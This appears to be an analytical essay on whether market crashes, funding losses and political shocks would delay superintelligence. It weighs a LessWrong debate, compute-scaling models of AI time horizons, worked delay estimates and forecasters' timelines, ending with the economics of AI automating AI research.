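# Whether economic and political shocks change when superintelligence arrives

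## The claim, the reply and the terms they use

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it. Several American and Chinese companies are working towards it, and they need money, specialised chips, electricity and government permission. A shock is a sudden economic or political event from outside AI research, such as a crash, a war or a new law, and it could take away any of these. Forecasters disagree about how much a shock would change their timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. Some expect a bad enough shock to delay superintelligence by years. Others think AI has already advanced so far that outside events can no longer affect its progress much.

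In April 2025, *Finance and AI Timelines* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI write, argued that a bear market (a long fall in share prices) would slow the AI companies down. In a reply that month, Mitchell Porter admitted to knowing little about finance and granted that the story made sense, but doubted that it mattered much (*All of Mitchell_Porter's Comments + Replies*). Whatever the economic and political circumstances, he wrote, a world with AI at the level of OpenAI's model o3 "is only a few more steps away from superintelligence".

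The post was itself a reply to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI agents take over most of a leading company's research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario's projections assume that investors keep paying, but the post's author did not think they would.

### How money becomes capability

Compute is the amount of calculation that chips can deliver, which depends on their number, their speed and how long they run. *AI 2027* gives rough figures for its price and power use. Its fictional company has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres that is equivalent to 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the 2024 benchmark, and draws 2 gigawatts. That is about $40,000 and 800 watts per H100 equivalent.

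Companies use compute to train new models, to test research ideas in experiments (usually much smaller than a full training run), and to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Experiments produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield a more capable model from the same compute. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute. A company with three times the compute and methods twice as efficient can train as if it had six times the compute.

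Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a critique of the scenario's finances, pointed out that algorithmic progress has also depended on rising budgets, which pay for researchers and their experiments. Some sources of algorithmic progress also run out. One large gain came from training with 8-bit numbers instead of the 32-bit numbers used in earlier models, and numbers can't be shortened indefinitely.

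Losing funding does not undo earlier progress, though, because the methods are still known and the chips are still installed. In a comment on Remmelt's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who tracks the cost of compute, observed that AI companies can cut research spending at short notice, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. A slump would therefore hurt cloud companies most and leave a glut of cheap compute. Remmelt found this alarming because researchers with cheap chips and no pressure to ship products might look for more efficient designs. But the glut would not last. Chips wear out and become obsolete, and Randaly argued that owners who rent them out below cost will be unable to replace them.

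Capability, the last link in the chain, is hard to measure on one scale. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Randaly objected, because a leap of mathematical intuition may take a person only seconds and still be beyond a machine.

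### The argument for delay

The post's author began with Nvidia, which was then worth $2.5 trillion because AI companies need the chips it designs. The author reasoned that an AI good enough to replace Nvidia's engineers would make the company worthless, so anyone buying its shares at that price must expect AI to be valuable without ever getting that good.

The author read the AI companies' own valuations in the same way. OpenAI was valued at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which promises to sell nothing before superintelligence, at $32 billion. If investors were paying mainly for a chance at superintelligence, a prize worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, the three should have been worth about the same unless their chances differed greatly. The author saw no reason to think OpenAI's chances were four times Anthropic's. OpenAI did have a famous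 brand and a huge number of users, so on this reading investors were buying a chance at the next Google or Facebook.

This is suggestive, but it gives no usable odds. A price of $32 billion for a prize of $10 trillion implies a chance of about one in 300, but adjusting for the years of waiting and the share of the prize that shareholders would keep could change that figure greatly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had earlier made a related argument, that expecting transformative AI, whether it turns out well or badly, should raise long-term real interest rates. Rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and they left open whether this meant that such AI is far off or that markets are badly wrong.

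The case for delay works even if investors have misjudged the technology, because they act on what they believe. If they fund AI as they would fund another search engine, they will also withdraw their money as they would from a search engine.

Investors tolerate losses for now, but they will ask for profits when a recession or a bear market comes, as one will sooner or later (the author thought the new American tariffs might bring one at once). An AI customer-service agent earns money now, while a superhuman AI researcher earns nothing until it leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. So the companies will move people and chips from research to products, perhaps within 12 to 18 months, and progress will slow. OpenAI might become a search engine with advertisements, and others would hire sales staff and spend their time fitting chatbots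 into large organisations. Sales might eventually pay for the data centres that AGI needs, but much later than investors' money would have.

A commenter under *Finance and AI Timelines* disputed the middle of this chain, arguing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already beaten a board that tried to remove him, so investors had little will or time to make him change course. It was also unclear what OpenAI could do for revenue that it was not doing already, and the one sure way to improve profits was to slash research spending. OpenAI also sent 20% of its revenue to Microsoft and was taking on tens of billions of dollars of debt, so it might never turn a profit. These are good objections to the idea of an orderly pivot to products, but they don't support the idea that progress would continue, since a company that slashes research or goes bankrupt slows down even more than one that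 changes its product line.

The two sides' financial arguments differ on whether progress itself would attract investment. Randaly projected OpenAI's research budget along the path that *AI 2027* assumes, from about $4 billion in 2024 to $183 billion in 2028, which is more than all the venture capital that went into business software worldwide in 2024. Investors want profit, Randaly argued, and will not put sums like that into a company that comes close to AGI while still losing money. One of the scenario's authors, who posts as elifland, answered that a company so close to AGI would have fast-growing revenue, and that investment would continue, though at a slower rate. So they also disagreed about how long a funding failure could delay AGI. Randaly thought it could slip to the mid-2030s, while elifland doubted that the drop-off would be so steep.

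The dependence can also turn into a loop. Polar, a commenter on Remmelt's post, described one in which models stop improving quickly, investors stop paying, the companies cut costs, and the models improve even less. A funding shock could start that loop, just as a technical disappointment could.

### The argument that little changes

o3 was new when Porter invoked it. OpenAI had first shown it in December 2024, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* recalls, and released it on 16 April 2025. It was a reasoning model: OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make it work through a problem at length before answering. In the course of one answer it could search the web, write and run code, and study images. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, reported that outside experts found 20% fewer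 major errors than in its predecessor, o1, on difficult real-world tasks. The company also judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold for AI self-improvement. It has since withdrawn the model from ChatGPT, so "o3-level" now names a point well in the past.

Porter offered his claim that only a few steps remained after o3 as an impression ("it seems to me"), and there were reasons for caution. *o3, Oh My*, a roundup of reactions to the model's preview, includes a warning from OpenAI's Noam Brown that people were reading too much into its score on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles. He noted that AI models have a long history of passing tests that supposedly required superintelligence and then underwhelming everyone. o3 did very poorly on the harder successor test, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

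*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a broader objection. It lists six problems, which are hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to reconcile with a model that makes a fifth fewer serious errors than its predecessor. But the list does show that Porter's wording is vague, because a step has no fixed length and "a few" steps could take two years or twenty.

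Porter also thought that existing hardware and software hold "enormous untapped latent capabilities", and that further brute scaling, meaning the same methods with more and more chips, is "just the dumbest way" to superintelligence. If he is right, a company that can no longer buy chips can still make progress. o3 supports his view only in part. Its reasoning came from a change in training method, as he would expect, but OpenAI had put ten times more compute into that training and credited the extra compute with clear gains. The model also did better the longer it was allowed to think, which uses more compute too. The capability may well have been latent, but drawing it out took a lot of compute.

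Porter's remaining premise is that someone would keep paying for frontier research after a crash. Google's Gemini 2.5 had recently taken the lead, which showed that such research can prosper inside a profitable company. Porter thought that Google and Elon Musk's xAI could survive a crash without outside help, and that Microsoft and Amazon might rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. China has a similar division between rich internet companies and the startups they back. If private funding failed altogether, fear of losing the AI race would probably lead the American and Chinese governments to pay.

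This is plausible up to a certain cost. Randaly calculated that even Google would have to sell a significant amount of stock or borrow heavily to keep scaling until 2028, but allowed that governments could fund scaling until 2030 or beyond. A state rescue has since gained advocates with quite different motives. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, object to the way market incentives took over two companies that claimed to serve humanity. Their proposal shows that the option is open to discussion, but not that a government would take it, or would do so to speed up AI development.

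Porter only needs the remaining steps to be few and short, and to be right about either the unused capability or the rich patrons. If the steps are few but each takes ten times more compute, his argument depends entirely on the patrons. The post's argument is harder to defend because it depends on a series of claims and fails if any one of them is false.

| Premise | Whose | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
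| Investors expect useful AI, not transformative AI | The post's author | The fall in AI shares and the data-centre votes of autumn 2026 |
| A market shock makes investors demand profit | The post's author | The tariffs of April 2025 and the eighteen months after them |
| People and money then leave research | The post's author | What the AI winters and the dot-com bust did to progress |
| Progress slows a great deal as a result | The post's author | How long a delay a loss of investment would cause |
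| Few steps remain after o3 | Porter | Whether AI that does AI research can take the last steps on existing chips |
| Existing hardware and software hold large unused capability | Porter | The same section, and What chip export controls did to AI in China |
| Rich companies or states keep the work going | Porter | The tariffs of April 2025 and the eighteen months after them; What the loss of Taiwan's chip factories would do |
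| A slowdown gives advocates of a pause their chance | Porter | Pauses by AI companies in 2026 and proposals for an enforced halt |

### What "the trajectory" can mean

Porter concluded that such changes "don't affect the trajectory much". He could have meant that they do not change whether superintelligence arrives, that they do not change the date much, or that they do not change who builds it and under what rules. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

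The two sides do not dispute whether superintelligence will arrive. The post's author expected that either kind of product business "may well eventually generate the cash" for the final push to AGI. The author was forecasting a delay, so showing that superintelligence will arrive anyway does not rebut the forecast.

The post's author and Mitchell Porter disagree about the date. The post's author thought that growth paid for out of sales would be "much slower". Porter named no year, but the few short steps he expected leave little room for a long delay. He also seemed to expect little delay from the tariffs, remarking that the world sees a few such upheavals every decade and that these were "not even the end of world trade".

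They also differ over who would build superintelligence. In the post, today's AI companies survive the slump by becoming ordinary technology businesses. Porter thought the venture-funded startup model might die out, leaving frontier AI to large, profitable companies and states. He added that this could give supporters of an AI pause a chance to push for an agreement between America and China. In the broad sense of "trajectory", his comment therefore describes a shock that changes the trajectory a good deal. His conclusion is consistent with the rest of his comment only if "trajectory" means whether superintelligence arrives, and perhaps roughly when.

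Mitchell Porter may have thought it unimportant who builds superintelligence. Elsewhere he recalled an old diagram that puts a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein close together at one end of a line and superintelligence far away at the other. He could imagine a similar argument that the differences among humans today are small compared with the world a superintelligence would create.

Mitchell Porter does not seem indifferent to when superintelligence arrives. In another comment he described "a no-brakes race towards superintelligence" and called a global pause "unlikely but not impossible". He guessed that alignment, the problem of making such a system want what is good for people, might take 20 or 50 years to solve without AI's help, but that with AI, years of that work could be done in months or weeks. If that is even roughly right, a crash that delayed superintelligence by two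 or three years while leaving alignment researchers with capable models and cheap compute could determine whether superintelligence turns out well for people.

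## How long a delay a loss of investment would cause

A crash could cause a one-time loss of compute or a lasting fall in compute growth, and the resulting delays would be very different. Suppose a company's compute triples every year. If the company loses two thirds of its chips and growth then returns to the old rate, it will stay one year behind its old path. If the company instead keeps all its chips but its compute only doubles each year from then on, the gap will keep widening. After three years it will have 8 times its starting compute instead of 27 times. The delay in this second case depends on how much progress was still needed when growth slowed.

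Most people who guessed at the effect of a crash did so in a sentence or two, without saying which kind of loss they meant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out the effects of a lasting fall in investment in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a model simple enough to follow in full.

### From compute to time horizon

The best-known measurements of time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its researchers found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew exponentially over the same years, so the horizon may have grown only because compute did. Whitfill and colleagues put that idea into equations. They write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for experimental compute and A for the efficiency of the methods, so that A × C is effective compute. Their first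 equation is

Y = F(A × C)

which means that the time horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments make methods improve faster. The A in the denominator means that each improvement is harder to find than the last, since researchers pick the easy ideas first. Economists have used equations like this for research in general since the 1990s, but this one is unusual because experimental compute is its only input. It leaves out researchers on the assumption that progress is held back by a shortage of chips rather than people.

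Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If methods improved very fast for a while, A^β would outgrow E^λ and the improvement would slow down. If they improved very slowly, E^λ would pull ahead and the improvement would speed up. So the growth rate of A settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

This is the model's steady state. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods get halfway to it within months when compute grows at its current rate, and take somewhat longer after compute growth slows.

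These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of something that quadruples every year leaves it doubling every year, because two doublings make a quadrupling.

The last ingredient is γ, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

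Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for bigger training runs and λ/β for better methods, which also depend on compute because they come from experiments. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β = 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times more training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods stayed the same. If methods also improve, the horizon grows at about 0.9 times the growth rate of compute.

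The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Porter believes that existing hardware holds large untapped capabilities. Even if it does, a company in the model whose compute stops growing would take longer and longer to reach each new one, because each improvement in its methods is harder to find than the last and the company can run no more experiments than before.

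### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the theory is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, with the same slope for models built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained several sizes of model with the same methods, so differences within a family should come almost entirely from compute. They measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from benchmark scores.

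The analysis used 30 data points spanning about a 10,000-fold range of compute. It gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted the same slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels. If the data fell on perfectly straight, parallel lines, it would have explained 100%.

The lines flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. The amount of text per parameter, and therefore training efficiency, varied with model size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, which raised the fit to 0.949.

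These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly any theory would predict that bigger models in a family do better, and a rising curve over a wide range often looks straight on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive, and they acknowledge that other models of progress could produce the same pattern. The flattening may also be real. When they allowed the returns to compute to diminish, the fit improved again, to 0.972, and some of the forecast delays became much longer. For example, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

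### The delay in OpenAI's own plan

To project compute for their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would continue afterwards at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep rising as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

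In this scenario, OpenAI spends everything it planned to spend, and growth slows only because the planned budget rises at a lower rate than before. Even without a crash, the delays are large. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because an AI model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Models therefore reach a given horizon later at 80%, and more of the wait falls in the slow years after 2028. For the same reason, a two-month horizon is delayed more than a one-month horizon. Superintelligence presumably lies far beyond either, so a lasting fall in compute growth would delay it even more, if the forecasting model still held that far out.

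### Weak points in the model

The biggest assumption is that labour never limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI methods faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their forecast only for the period before such an explosion, if one ever happens. Anyone who expects AI to take over research within a few years will therefore not find their forecast of a seven-year delay very persuasive.

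Accounting for human researchers changes the estimate only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let both labour and compute contribute to new methods, and give labour about two thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6 times a year, far more slowly than its compute, and because training runs need chips however many researchers there are. The 45% figure assumes that hiring continues as before, but in a crash the companies would probably stop hiring too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%. AI that replaced human researchers would change the figure much more.

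The forecast uses an out-of-date spending plan. It relies on a 2025 news report whose headline gave a figure of $350 billion, but Kiplinger's *The Risks of an AI Bubble* (2026) puts OpenAI's data-centre plans at $800 billion through 2030. The two totals may not cover the same things, but a bigger plan from the same starting point means faster growth before 2030 and so a shorter delay.

It does not remove the slowdown, though. Kiplinger gives the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as $380 billion in 2025, $700 billion in 2026 (up 84%) and an expected $1 trillion in 2027 (up 43%), after which it should level off. When spending is flat, the amount of compute a company can buy each year grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, which one LessWrong commenter puts at about 1.4 times a year after inflation.

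A more awkward problem is that since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every four months instead of every seven. If γ had stayed the same, compute growth would have had to rise from about fivefold a year to about 17-fold. The figures for training compute show no such rise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review commissioned by governments, still gives fivefold growth a year.

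Another LessWrong commenter suggested in 2025 that progress may have sped up because the companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which had been a minor part of training and was catching up with the initial training on text. OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3 fits this explanation. If so, the faster pace was a one-time gain, and the old relation between compute and horizon may return. Otherwise, progress depends on something the model leaves out, and a loss of compute might slow it less than the model implies.

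A company could also lessen the effect of lost investment by moving chips from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks that training takes only about a tenth of research compute and experiments take the rest. On that assumption, a company with a frozen budget could double its training compute by giving up about one experiment in nine. This would postpone the slowdown but also slow the search for better methods.

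### A worked example of a lasting fall

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching a work month of 167 hours would take about 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If a crash halves the logarithmic growth rate of compute, compute grows about 2.2 times a year instead of 5 times. If the horizon slows in proportion, it doubles every eight months and reaches 167 hours in 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months.

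A loss of investment probably wouldn't slow compute growth immediately. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has put about half of his share portfolio into AI companies, pointed out that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, because companies have ordered chips and started data centres that will come into use even if they cut spending tomorrow. He thought the effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear.

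A two-year lag changes the result completely for near goals and less for distant ones:

| Horizon to reach, starting from 16 hours | No slowdown | Growth halves at once | Growth halves after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 32 months |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 82 months | 58 months |

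Once the lag is included, the work month arrives before the slowdown begins. The most defensible form of Porter's position is that a crash comes too late to matter if the remaining steps are few and quick, even if every link between money and progress is as strong as the advocates of delay believe.

The lag is less reliable than it looks in the table, because it applies to the total number of chips, and a company under pressure can change what its chips do within weeks. If it moves half of its research chips to serving paying customers, its research compute falls by half even if it cancels no chip orders. If research compute had been growing 5 times a year, this sets it back about five months.

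The lower rows are also uncertain, because nobody knows what a horizon of ten work years would mean in practice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, doubts that any finite horizon marks the point at which AI could replace a company's programmers. No particular horizon marks superintelligence either, so the table can show how delays grow for more distant milestones but can't give a date for its arrival.

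### A worked example of a one-time loss

Around the end of 2025, a LessWrong commenter estimated that by 2031 AI companies could train models with 200 to 400 times the compute that went into the models in use at the time of the comment. The commenter thought that if AI turned out to be a bubble, compute in 2031 might be as little as a third of that.

A bust that caused a threefold loss would cause a delay of about one year. Growth of 200 to 400 times over five years is 2.9 to 3.3 times a year, and at those rates, making up the loss would take 11 to 12.5 months. If the same growth took six years, making up the loss would take 13 to 15 months.

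The commenter expected only a threefold loss from the bursting of a bubble because some companies, such as Google, would probably survive in reasonable shape. The survivors could hire researchers from failed rivals and take over their nearly finished data-centre sites. Only one company would need to keep going, with 2 to 4 gigawatts of training compute by 2030 and the same amount again to serve customers. Annual revenue of $40–80 billion should cover this, and Google had spent about that much on data centres for years. The estimate therefore assumes that chips would end up concentrated in a few companies after a crash. It would look too optimistic if competition rules or a rescue of the weaker companies kept the chips spread out.

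In the Whitfill model, one year is also an upper limit on the delay from a loss of this kind, as long as compute returns to its old growth rate. A company that loses chips still has its methods, so it falls the full year behind only gradually, as it runs fewer experiments.

But growth may well not return to its old rate. The 200-to-400-fold path was already expected to flatten around 2029–2031, as training spending reached the limit of what companies can afford. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and only about 2-fold a year around 2030. If compute doubles each year, a company needs 19 months to make up a threefold loss. If it grows only 1.4-fold a year, because cheaper chips are the only source of added compute, the company needs more than three years. The same crash would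 therefore cause a longer delay if it came late in the boom.

### Estimates made before a crash

In October 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated a chance of about 25% that the Nasdaq share index would fall by 20% and stay down for six months at some point in the next few years. He expected most such falls to have little effect on AI, though he supposed they would slow progress slightly. A commenter asked how the effect could be so small, since AI companies need to raise huge sums for data centres and for the skilled people who produce training data, and a crisis could make investors unwilling to fund either.

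Mowshowitz was mainly describing a fall in share prices, while the commenter was describing a loss of funding. A fall in share prices need not reduce spending, because a company that pays for its data centres out of profits can keep building whatever its shares are worth. Both could be right, since a fall in share prices alone might do little harm and a loss of funding might do a great deal.

In his original post, Todd expected a crash in AI shares to lengthen timelines modestly, because startups without revenue would struggle to raise money. He thought a halving of share prices might add a couple of years to his own estimate. A reader then argued that AI depends on investment more than most technologies, since its progress comes from exponential growth in compute and in the number of people working on it. Todd agreed that progress would slow a lot if investment fell significantly and stayed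 down. But he noted that investment could hold up even if shares crashed, especially because the revenues of the hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon) don't depend much on the business cycle.

He also admitted that this defence had weakened since he first wrote, because the hyperscalers' spending had risen a great deal relative to their revenue and they funded much more of it by borrowing. The reader was more convinced by his point that past investment had already secured compute, and became less worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other, as Polar had described under Remmelt's post. A two-year delay before the shortage begins gives new results time to bring investors back.

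Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, thought a recession could very plausibly reduce speculative research, including research towards AGI, and that people greatly underrated this possibility. He thought fashion drove much of the spending on AI at the time, with old companies adding chatbots to look modern and startups spending heavily on products that few people wanted. But he doubted that a recession would delay AGI very much. He expected AI development to remain profitable but to stay closer to what consumers would pay for. He was more worried about alignment research at the AI companies, which he thought a recession could badly hurt.

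In 2026 the investor and author Ruchir Sharma made a similar forecast for the economy. He said the damage from a popped AI bubble would be "severe but not permanent", and that AI would keep advancing after the speculation had faded, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026). He was describing a one-time loss, and he assumed that AI would recover from a crash as earlier technological revolutions did.

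The economist Paul Krugman is less hopeful about the recovery in *After the Bubble Bursts*, which he wrote when hyperscaler shares had already fallen 27% from their peak. He argues from earlier bubbles that a bust would almost surely cause a recession, and that unemployment would stay high for several years. He is writing about the whole economy, and AI spending could recover sooner than employment. But if lenders and customers stay cautious for years, a one-time loss of investment would start to resemble a lasting fall.

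People who expect growth in AI investment to slow even without a crash predict the longest delays. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in a debate that the largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3–5 million and that costs had since risen by about two and a half orders of magnitude. After another rise of that size, a training run in 2030 would cost $500 billion, which no technology company could pay. If AI has not begun to transform the economy by then, he expects progress to taper off, and AGI could take "quite a long time".

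In the Whitfill model, if compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 1.4 times, its logarithmic growth rate falls to about a fifth of what it was, and progress that used to take one year takes almost five. If the boom ended in 2030, AGI that had been due in 2032 would be nearly ten years away instead of two, and would arrive around 2040. A company that was a year behind schedule in 2030 would get there almost five years later still, because it would have to make up that year at the slower pace.

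If AGI would otherwise come well before spending reaches its limit, a threefold loss of compute delays it by about a year. If AGI would have come just before the limit, the same loss pushes the last part of the work into the slower period that follows, and may delay AGI by several years. This is how a small shock could cause a large delay, and why Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo can hold such different views without disagreeing much about economics.

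Some of these estimates also mix two effects of a crash. A commenter on *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* distinguished finance as an input to AGI from finance as an indicator of it, and the discussion there shows how easily people confuse the two. A crash delays AGI by taking money away from research. It may also show that investors have learned something discouraging about the technology, in which case AGI was always further off than people believed, and the crash didn't cause that extra time. Todd's estimate of a couple of years may include some of each, since he mentioned that a crash could reveal lower expectations of near-term deployment.

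### What forecasts assume about shocks

Published timelines mostly leave these shocks out. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its dates for an Automated Coder, its term for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

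In the August update, the AI Futures Project also clarified what its dates mean. It admitted that it had never been very clear about whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its supporting documents implied that it had allowed for non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. From then on, it made its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible.

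It gave government intervention as an example of what this excludes, so the medians leave out political shocks such as a halt or a new law. They probably leave out a crash too, because a company that can't pay for chips is not going as fast as the technology allows. The medians are therefore not evidence that shocks don't matter.

The AI Futures Project's model does allow for a gradual slowdown. In a reply to a reader, the project said the model assumes that growth in compute and human labour will slow over time, which is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In the August update, one forecaster added that the compute figures dated from the previous December and that he had since begun to expect more capital spending.

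Kwa's METR model treats money similarly. He takes the path of compute as given, adds human labour and the share of research tasks that AI can do, and arrives at 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will have superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. The wall he describes combines slower growth in compute and labour from about 2030 with a lack of new ideas and of useful new things to spend money on. A loss of investment could cause the slower growth by itself, but the other two would require bad luck in research as well.

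Kwa also gives labour a weight of between 12% and 35% of the combined contribution to research, much less than the figure of about 67% in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues. These weights are guesses and rough estimates, but they affect the length of the delay a good deal. The lower the weight of labour, the more a fall in compute slows research and the less extra researchers can make up for it, unless AI supplies them in enormous numbers.

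Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a model called GATE that includes the economy but leaves out crashes. In the model, AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. *Announcing GATE* explains that an imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming to give a typical household the best possible life. This planner never panics or runs out of credit. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that the main trends in AI can continue until 2030, but it lists changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons why they might not.

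A forecast of what will happen has to add these risks back in. Mowshowitz gives a 25% chance of a serious fall in the Nasdaq. If every such fall caused a one-time loss that delayed superintelligence by a year, the average arrival date would be three months later. If every such fall led to the slow growth that Kokotajlo describes and delayed superintelligence by eight years, the average would be two years later. The median might hardly move in either case, because there is a 75% chance that no such fall occurs.

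## Whether AI that does AI research can take the last steps on existing chips

The delays in the last section all rest on the assumption that research slows when the supply of chips stops growing. That may hold only while people do the research. An AI that could replace an AI researcher would run on chips that companies already own, and each improvement it made would let those chips run more or better AI researchers. Progress could then continue, and perhaps accelerate, without new investment. Whitfill and colleagues left this possibility, called a software-only intelligence explosion, out of their forecast. It is the strongest reason to think that only technical steps matter from here on.

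### How the loop would work

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suppose that someone invents an AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does, and that each copy needs a fixed amount of effective compute to run. If the company then makes its methods twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. In a simple version of their model, labour, L, joins experimental compute, E, in the ideas equation from the last section:

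growth rate of A ∝ (L^s × E^(1−s))^λ / A^β

The bracket measures research effort, and s is labour's share of it, so adding 1% more researchers raises effort by s%. If the chips are fixed, E stays constant, but L grows in step with A, the efficiency of the methods. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(sλ − β). If sλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If sλ is smaller than β, progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the growing AI workforce can make up for.

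The estimates in the last section imply that progress would slow down. This calculation uses two thirds for s, 0.95 for λ/β and 1 for λ, its highest value, at which researchers never duplicate one another's work. When methods become twice as efficient, the AI workforce doubles and research effort rises by a factor of 1.59, but the next improvement is 2.07 times as hard to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.3 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the fourth would take more than 13 months.

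But λ/β could well be higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists published estimates with central values between 0.8 and 4, including one of 1.89 for language models. At 1.89, the next improvement is only 1.44 times as hard to find, and each doubling takes about 9% less time than the last. Efficiency in the equation then becomes infinite after five and a half years, which is impossible in reality, but the early stages are still informative. The first four doublings would take 21 months, compared with 24 at a steady pace, so such an explosion could look like ordinary progress for quite a while.

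*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The paper's reasons are that ideas may get harder to find too quickly or some other input may run short. On existing chips, compute for experiments is the input most likely to run short.

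### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A researcher with little compute can design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and think harder about which to run. How far this can make up for the missing compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The equation above assumes that σ is 1, so more labour always helps, though by less each time. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, the scarce input caps research effort, however much of the other there is.

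Suppose a company starts with one unit of labour, one of experimental compute and one of research effort, and labour and compute have equal weight. The company then adds AI researchers but no chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
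| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

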